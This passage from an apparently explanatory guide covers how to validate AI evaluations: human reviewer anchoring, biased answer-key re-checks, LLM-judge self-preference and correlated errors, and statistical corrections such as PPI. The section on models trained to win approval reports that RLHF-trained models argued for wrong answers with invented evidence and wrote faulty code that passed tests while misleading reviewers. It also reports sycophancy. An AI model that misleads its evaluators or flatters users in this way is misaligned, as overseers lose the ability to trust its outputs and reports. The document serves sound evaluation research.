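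The themes were a matter of interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules for what to count. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors of this second kind in 1,000 figures. At that rate, reviewers would catch about 62, and the recorded error rate would be about 6% when the true rate is 20%. Everyone saw the AI's figure, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

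Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66%). A validator who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that these reviewers were more lenient.

Counting edits is not a reliable test of reviewers' independence either. In the video-labeling study *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators left only 24.2% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged, but they deleted none. They may have been adjusting the AI's segments when, working alone, they would have divided the video differently.

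### Models trained to win approval

Seeing the AI's answer first can influence reviewers, and training can also make wrong answers harder for them to spot. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from a second model trained on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that RLHF can teach a model to convince people without making it more accurate.

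The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared how people judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

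| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions; general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three rows. In the first, people did worse than a coin toss. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

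When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and people with more time might have done better. In the programming task, the researchers used the two simple tests in place of human approval because they had too few human ratings to train on.

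Later work has mostly studied a related problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models the effect mathematically and measures it as the average rate at which a model endorses a false belief implied by the user's prompt. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites a 2025 finding that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. These findings support the concern that an answer can win approval without being correct, but they do not repeat Wen and colleagues' measurement of how often people misjudge a model's work.

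If a reviewer answers the question before reading the model's argument, the argument cannot influence her answer. When reviewing a program, she can write tests from the task description before reading the code.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

Even if people create the labels without seeing the AI's answers, those answers can affect the labels later, for example by determining which ones get rechecked. Similarly, a hospital might compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, and give a third, better test only to patients for whom the first two disagree. This is called discrepant analysis. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

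The same thing happens when a company re-checks an answer key wherever an AI disagrees with it. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The key is also right on 900, and both are wrong on 40. A perfect expert then re-checks the 120 disagreements and corrects the key.

| | Questions | Marked before re-check | Marked after re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, key right | 840 | Right | Right |
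| AI right, key wrong | 60 | Wrong | Right |
| AI wrong, key right | 60 | Wrong | Wrong |
| AI wrong, key wrong | 40 | Right | Right |
| Measured accuracy | 1,000 | 88% | 94% |

The AI's true accuracy is still 90%. Every correction was right, but each could only raise the score, because the expert never looked at the 40 questions where the AI and the key had the same wrong answer. After a perfect re-check of the disagreements, measured accuracy equals true accuracy plus the share of questions with these shared errors, so it is an upper limit on true accuracy. Even for an AI that answered by tossing a coin, measured accuracy would rise from 50% to 55%.

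The procedure also distorts comparisons between AIs. Suppose a second AI is just as accurate and also scored 88% on the original key, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's. If the expert re-checks only the first AI's disagreements, the second AI scores about 89% on the corrected key, while the first scores 94%. A benchmark's maintainers should therefore not choose which answers to re-check based on a single model's disagreements with the key.

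The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements too. If the expert examines 220 of the 880 agreements and finds 10 mistakes, there are probably about 40 among all 880. Subtracting these from the 940 answers marked right gives 900, or 90%, with a range of roughly 87% to 92%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe variants that sample agreements, but say more research is needed to establish whether they remove enough of the bias. The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the expert does not make the same mistakes.

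### TheoPhysEval

A recent physics benchmark shows why people correct answer keys in this way. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which an expert had solved. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

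Leaving those errors in the key would have understated Astra's ability. But the paper's main text describes no similar check of the answers that Astra and the experts had agreed on from the start. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would still count as correct. Two such cases would put Astra's true score at 47 out of 50, or 94%.

The expert and the agent probably rarely reach the same wrong answer, because the answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess, and two unrelated errors would seldom produce the same one. Their wrong answers could still match if both relied on the same faulty formula. Some experts also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which could have introduced an AI's mistake into the answer key. For two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, the researchers adjusted the grading to accept the choices they had seen in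 the agents' answers.

Re-deriving all 49 agreed answers would be better than re-deriving a small random sample. If a second expert re-derived 10 chosen at random and found no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be 11 mistakes among the 49. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem takes a leading specialist about a day or less, so re-deriving all 49 would take up to about 49 days of expert time, and more if the experts came from neighboring fields.

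Maintainers should also keep the old answer key. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, calls for checking the reference derivations at each update and recording every version. Anyone can then score a model with both keys and see how much of an improvement came from the corrections.

### Answering first, then looking

Blind review, in which reviewers have not seen the AI's answer, prevents them from anchoring on it. If reviewers will use the AI in their work, a validator can also measure its effect on them by recording their answers before and after they see its output.

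1. Draw cases at random and hide the AI's answer, its score and anything else that gives them away, such as the order of the queue.
2. Have the reviewer record an answer and a confidence level, and lock both.
3. Show the AI's output. The reviewer may now give a different answer, and records why.
4. Have a second expert, who has seen neither answer, judge every case where the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's, and a random sample of those where they matched.

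According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), readers in the MASAI breast-screening trial followed a similar order, viewing each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. Reviewers' reasons for changes are worth recording because they can reveal misplaced trust. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

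Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no cases give these results, with the first row estimated from a random sample:

| Reviewer's first answer | Reviewer's final answer | Cases | AI right | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as AI's | Unchanged | 800 | 768 | 768 |
| Different | Switched to AI's | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Different | Unchanged | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The reviewers' final answers matched the AI's in 920 of 1,000 cases, so using those answers as labels would put the AI's accuracy at 92%. The AI was actually right in 858 cases, or 85.8%. Seeing its output still helped the reviewers, who were right in 878 cases before seeing it and 898 afterward.

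The validator should count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. When the AI was right and the reviewer wrong, reviewers switched to the AI's answer in 70 of 90 cases, or 78%. When the AI was wrong and the reviewer right, they switched in 50 of 110, or 45%. Reviewers could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up a correct answer almost half the time when the AI contradicted it. If the two rates were equal, reviewers would be following the AI regardless of whether it was right.

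The procedure takes longer than ordinary review, so a company may want to run it on a few hundred random cases and let staff see the AI's output in the rest. Reviewers may rush their first answer if they know they will get a second chance. To check for this, the company can compare their first answers with those of reviewers who never see the AI's output. The blind answers can later help correct the scores of an AI grader, which has its own biases.

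The accuracy of blind answers depends on the reviewers' skill. The least experienced radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study missed 31% of aneurysms when they worked without the AI. If a hospital used their blind readings as labels, it would count many of the AI's correct findings as false alarms.

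## When one AI grades another

Expert review is slow and expensive, so many companies use an AI to grade outputs instead. An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores another model's outputs. Its prompt contains the task, the output, usually some instructions on what to reward, and sometimes a reference answer. The grader returns a mark, a pass or fail, or a choice between two outputs. When choosing between two, graders often favour an output because of its position in the prompt, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

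In the earlier example, a second copy of a model grades its replies to customers' emails. Suppose the model works for a shop that takes back clothes for 30 days but laptops for only 14, and it tells a laptop buyer that she has 30. The copy makes the same mistake and passes the reply, so their shared error stays hidden. On another email, the copy compares the model's reply with an equally good one from a rival model and picks the one that sounds like its own writing. This is self-preference, and it distorts comparisons between models. Putting the shop's returns policy in the grader's prompt should expose the laptop mistake, but it would not remove the self-preference.

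### Self-preference

A grader may often pick its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, shown in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. They also had it choose between two other models' answers, one designated as the target, and subtracted how often it picked the target both times from the first count.

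LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers, picking them in 19.3% of comparisons and the target in 42.2%. In all, eight models favoured their own outputs, nine disfavoured them and three were near zero. A score near zero does not prove that a grader is fair. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, and the target just as rarely, so it was probably choosing by position.

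These results depend on the two models used to determine which answers were equal. Their marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance. If both models undervalue something LongCat does well, LongCat's preference for its own answers may be justified. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the two models about which pairs were equal 79.8% of the time. Yang and his co-authors also argue that the subtraction removes general preferences, such as one for long answers. It probably removes them only in part, because a grader that favors long answers and also writes them will pick its own answers more often than it picks a typical target's.

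In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether graders are biased or merely unable to judge hard items. The most worrying evidence of self-preference comes from cases in which a grader votes for its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But these are questions that the grader could not answer, so it may be guessing, and it might vote just as readily for a wrong answer that it did not write. The researchers therefore built a baseline:

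1. Take a question that the grader got wrong and another model got right.
2. Record the probability that the grader votes for its own wrong answer over the right one.
3. Replace the grader's answer with a third model's wrong answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Three of their results show how much the baseline matters:

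| Grader and questions | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 31% | 36% | −5 points |

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was larger for some models, notably the bigger Qwen2.5 models. The graders were mostly older models, and for open-ended tasks such as translation, other AI models decided which answer was better.

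The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that some models favour their own work and others do not, so an average over many models reveals little about any particular grader. Neither study can fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for the style it writes in.

A validator also has to worry about the votes for wrong answers that the baseline accounts for. Qwen2.5-72B gave 54% of its vote to its own wrong answers in mathematics. Using it to grade only other models' work would avoid the 20 points of self-preference, but about 34% of its vote would still go to wrong answers. To reduce that figure, the company needs a grader that is better at mathematics, or an answer key.

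Telling an AI grader whose work it is marking can create a bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose, so a grader could not recognise its own style. When the graders did not know who had made a choice, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same mark.

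The researchers then labelled the choices, sometimes falsely. Choices labelled as the grader's own received an average rating of about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's received about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten graders gave higher ratings to choices labelled as their own. A company should therefore remove model names and other signs of authorship before grading, and start a fresh session, since the original conversation shows that the model produced the work.

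Changing the graders' instructions can help too. Yang and colleagues had the strongly biased graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This method reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

### Grading similar models

Using a different model as the grader does not remove the problem if the two models think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with chance-adjusted agreement. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models with the same accuracy would reach:

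similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

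The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate the models were and how similar they were to each other. Nine grader models then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key. On average, the correlation between a grader's marks and the models' similarity to that grader was 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

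Part of the 0.84 correlation arises because better models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble capable graders. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, so similarity still had an effect. Shared errors could explain this without favouritism, because a grader without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, and similar models make more of the same mistakes.

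*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions to measure how often they make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old grader with a better one may therefore reduce its errors, but a larger share of its remaining errors may match those of the model it grades.

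The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose the grader gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Suppose also that a weaker model and a stronger model each give the same wrong answer as the grader on 60% of the questions that the model and the grader both get wrong.

| Model being graded | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score from the grader | True accuracy |
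|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 550 | 90 | 64% | 60% |
| Stronger model | 760 | 36 | 80% | 90% |
| Copy of the grader | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Perfect model | 800 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

Shared errors raise the weaker model's score by four points. The stronger model loses ten points because the grader marks it wrong on many questions that only the stronger model got right. This matches the finding by Kim's team that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In the example, the grader can't distinguish the perfect model from the stronger one. A grader that reads a model's reasoning may do better, since it can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it would not have found itself.

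### How often two models are wrong together

Error correlation is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would give. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first model accepts a share p1 of false claims, the second accepts a share p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

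both wrong = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

The first term is what independent errors would give, and the second is the extra overlap. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% |
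| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second model misses one in four of the first model's mistakes, rather than the one in twenty expected from its 5% error rate alone. The two models can both be wrong on at most 5% of cases, because the better one is wrong no more often than that.

A common precaution is using a grader from a different model family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Gorbett and his co-authors tested this with 15 open models from five families, on five sets of claims. They read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but shared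 error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the partner from the other family accepts 23% of false claims instead of 20%, shared error rises to 9.0%. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a validator learns far more by testing the pair than by looking up who made the models.

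Using probes to read a model's internal activity, instead of reading its text answers, had a similar effect. With both methods adjusted to accept the same share of claims, shared error was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. In every test the models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and errors may overlap more when one model grades another's writing.

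### Contradiction checks

The formula for shared error requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each one separately. For the shop, the pair might be "a customer can return a laptop after 20 days" and "a customer cannot return a laptop after 20 days". If both models accept both statements, they must both have accepted a false one, which is clear without looking up the policy.

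Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true statement. The check finds only these 6, so it shows that shared error is at least 6%, when the actual rate is 10%.

The check cannot detect consistent errors. If both models say that the customer can return the laptop and reject the opposite statement, their answers are the same as they would be if the shop had a 30-day return policy, so no analysis of those answers can show whether the models are right. The number of contradictions gives a minimum number of errors, and the researchers prove that unlabelled answers cannot establish a higher minimum without assumptions about which claims are true.

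How many errors the check finds depends on how the models tend to answer. A model that answers yes to nearly everything contradicts itself constantly. With the models' ordinary text answers, the check caught 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, but after an adjustment for this tendency to answer yes, it caught 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the adjusted answers two models agreed on were false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. A model trained to answer consistently would produce hardly any contradictions, however often it was wrong. Many contradictions are therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but a lack of them is not a reason to trust the pair.

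The pairs also need to be written carefully, because if both statements in a pair are true, the check will count an error when two models correctly accept both.

The probes' confidence can help find the consistent errors. Of all the claims that both probes accepted, 10% were false. In the tenth of those claims where the less confident probe was closest to changing its verdict, 23% were false. Someone with little time for review could start there. But this misses the errors that both models make confidently, so it does not replace a random sample.

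### Panels of graders

Some companies have several models grade each output and take a majority vote. This works well if the graders make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The graders had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each pair. Kohli calculated how many independent graders the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

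effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of graders and ρ is now the average error correlation between them. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding graders with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. All nine graders agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using models from different companies did not help much here either. The three most correlated pairs of graders all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the graders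 to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Ambiguity in the sentence pairs is not the main reason the panel was worth so few votes. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and this test counted a grader as wrong when it disagreed with most of the 100 people. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with fixed answers.

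A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling online shops' product data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as graders. By the same formula, these were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Graders from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, and graders from different families 0.34, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Kohli's panel was sometimes less accurate than its best member, but a company can identify that member only if it has correct labels to test the graders on.

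Graders of different types may also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one non-LLM grader made with high confidence. Three language models graded the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with the roughly 121 the researchers would have expected.

AI forecasters also err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. Error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so this figure is not comparable with the others. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical.

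Scores from a panel of graders cannot reveal an error that all the graders share. Suppose three graders each give two extra points to any answer that sounds confident. An answer worth 6 might get 8, 8 and 9. The average is 8.3, and the close agreement makes it look reliable. Comparing the graders shows only where they differ, and all three scores include the two extra points. According to Gorbett and colleagues, Afrin and Shihab established in 2026 that averaging does not remove an error common to all graders and that the scores alone cannot identify it. The same applies when several AI-written studies appear to confirm one another.

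### Checking a grader against other AI outputs

To find an error that a whole panel of AI graders shares, a company needs evidence from outside the panel, usually a reference set of answers with trusted labels. The reference set won't reveal the error if its labels contain it too, for example because people approved labels that an AI suggested, or because they favor confident answers as the graders do. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how far a reference set shares the graders' errors. The method isn't ready for use, because every real panel the researchers tried failed the preliminary test of its assumptions.

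Asking the graded model about itself is no better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, including their caution and wordiness, then collected 2,500 of their responses to ordinary requests. Three AI graders rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No AI grader rated models from its own company.

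The models' questionnaire answers about their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with the user, correlated with the AI ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. A company that compared only the questionnaire and the AI ratings would conclude that each confirmed the other. The pattern appeared for only one of five traits in a study of 25 models, and Contreras calls it "suggestive, not established".

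Averaged over all five traits, the models' self-descriptions had little relation to either the human or the AI ratings. Those two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution. A grader that rates one quality much as people do may therefore match them poorly on another. A company should compare its grader with blind human ratings separately for each quality it reports, and can then use those ratings to correct the grader's scores.

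## Correcting an AI grader with human-labelled samples

A company can estimate how often an AI grader is wrong, and correct the grader's overall score, by having people label a small random sample of the outputs it has marked. The company doesn't need to know why the grader errs. The correction doesn't fix mistakes in individual marks.

Suppose the shop's model has written 10,000 replies to customers, and the grader passes 8,000 of them. Taking the marks at face value, the shop would report a pass rate of 80% with a margin of error of 0.8 points. To correct this figure, it takes these steps:

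1. Finish adjusting the grader's prompt, using other replies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that a grader tuned on the labelled sample makes fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, so the correction comes out too small.
2. Draw 200 of the 10,000 replies at random, whatever marks they received.
3. Have people label each one good or bad without seeing the grader's mark.
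4. Compare the labels with the marks, and count each kind of mistake.
5. Use these counts to correct the 80%.
6. Widen the margin of error to allow for having only 200 labels.

Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Grader failed | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The grader passed 138 of 145 good replies, a sensitivity of 95%, and rejected 33 of 55 bad ones, a specificity of 60%. It therefore passed 40% of the bad replies.

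### The sensitivity-specificity correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI graders.

Let θ be the true share of good replies, p the share that the grader passes, q1 its sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The grader passes some good replies correctly and some bad replies by mistake, so

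p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), which is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%.

The first equation also shows that this grader understates differences between models. A model whose replies were all bad would score 40%, and one whose replies were all good would score 95%. If a model improved from 50% good replies to 60%, its score would rise by only 5.5 points. The grader overrates any model with fewer than about 89% good replies and underrates any model with more.

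The divisor, q1 + q0 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the numbers above it, and a worse grader would magnify errors further. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of unlabelled replies (9,800), and m0 and m1 are the numbers that people labelled bad and good (55 and 145). The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this, or 8.1 points.

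That is worse than ignoring the grader. People called 145 of the 200 replies good, which alone gives an estimate of 72.5% with a margin of 6.2 points. The correction uses the labels only to measure the grader's error rates and ignores the share of good replies in the random sample. Lee and colleagues reduce the correction's margin by choosing how many good and bad cases to label. For the shop, labelling about 117 good and 83 bad replies would reduce it to 7.5 points, but somebody would have to know which replies were good before choosing them.

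The paper's formula implies that, if half of all outputs are good, a grader needs sensitivity and specificity of at least 85% before this correction beats using the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

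Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It measures how far the grader's pass rate is off in the labelled sample, and subtracts that from its pass rate on everything else:

corrected rate = grader's rate on unlabelled replies − (grader's rate in sample − people's rate in sample)

In the sample, the grader passed 160 replies and people passed 145, so the grader's pass rate was 7.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 7.5 points from 80% gives 72.5%, again about 73%.

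The margin is now 5.2 points. It depends mostly on how much the grader's marks and people's labels differ from reply to reply, and they differ on only 29 of 200. Without a grader, the shop would need about 277 labels to get the same margin, so the grader saves the shop about 77 labels.

All the estimates so far are about 73% because the grader passed 80% of the sample as well as 80% of all replies. The benefit of PPI is easier to see with an unlucky draw. Suppose only 138 of the 200 sampled replies had been good, so that the estimate from the labels alone would be 69%. Suppose also that the grader passed 156 of the 200, or 78%. Since it passed 80% of all replies, the sample probably contains slightly too many bad replies. PPI adjusts for this, giving an estimate of 80 − (78 − 69), or 71%.

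If the grader is poor, subtracting its marks can add more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the grader a weight λ:

corrected rate = people's rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled replies − grader's rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. For the shop, the best λ is about 0.67. The table compares the methods, assuming a sensitivity of exactly 95% and a specificity of exactly 60%.

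| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Labels needed for the same margin without a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 73% | 6.2 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 73% | 8.1 points | 116 |
| PPI | 73% | 5.2 points | 277 |
| PPI++ | 73% | 4.9 points | 316 |

The order of the three corrections holds beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the grader is perfect. It also proves that for pass-or-fail marks, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be.

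They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a tenth of the votes as labels. With the raw marks, the 90% interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of grader and rival. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the sensitivity-specificity correction. The graders were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and didn't help, since the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given narrower intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points.

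A small sample can also make a grader look perfect. If the grader matches all 30 human labels, prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects nothing and the margin of error is too narrow, even though the grader could still be wrong on up to 10% of outputs. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one that the grader wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, and disclosing the addition.

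### Why a grader can at most double the labels

Marking more outputs soon stops helping. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased correction of pass-or-fail marks can make a random sample of labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true labels. For the shop, ρ² is 0.375 and the ceiling is 1.6, so its 200 labels can never be worth more than 320. With 10,000 marked replies they are already worth 316, and marking a million would add only about four more. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and adds almost nothing below 0.2.

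Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader's marks are right no more often than the graded model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The company therefore needs at least half as many labels as it would without the grader.

Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader makes 100 marking mistakes. At best, the grader fails all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Half of its fails are then mistaken, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. At worst, the grader passes everything. It is still right 90% of the time, but its marks carry no information, so each human label is worth only one.

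This limit matters most for the newest models. A company usually has to grade them with older or weaker ones, so the grader may well make more mistakes than the model it grades. The newest models also tend to score within a few points of each other, so comparing them takes many labels. Measuring a 90% pass rate to within one point takes about 3,460 labels, and a grader no more accurate than the model could reduce that to 1,730 at best. On research-level questions, each label might take an expert a day.

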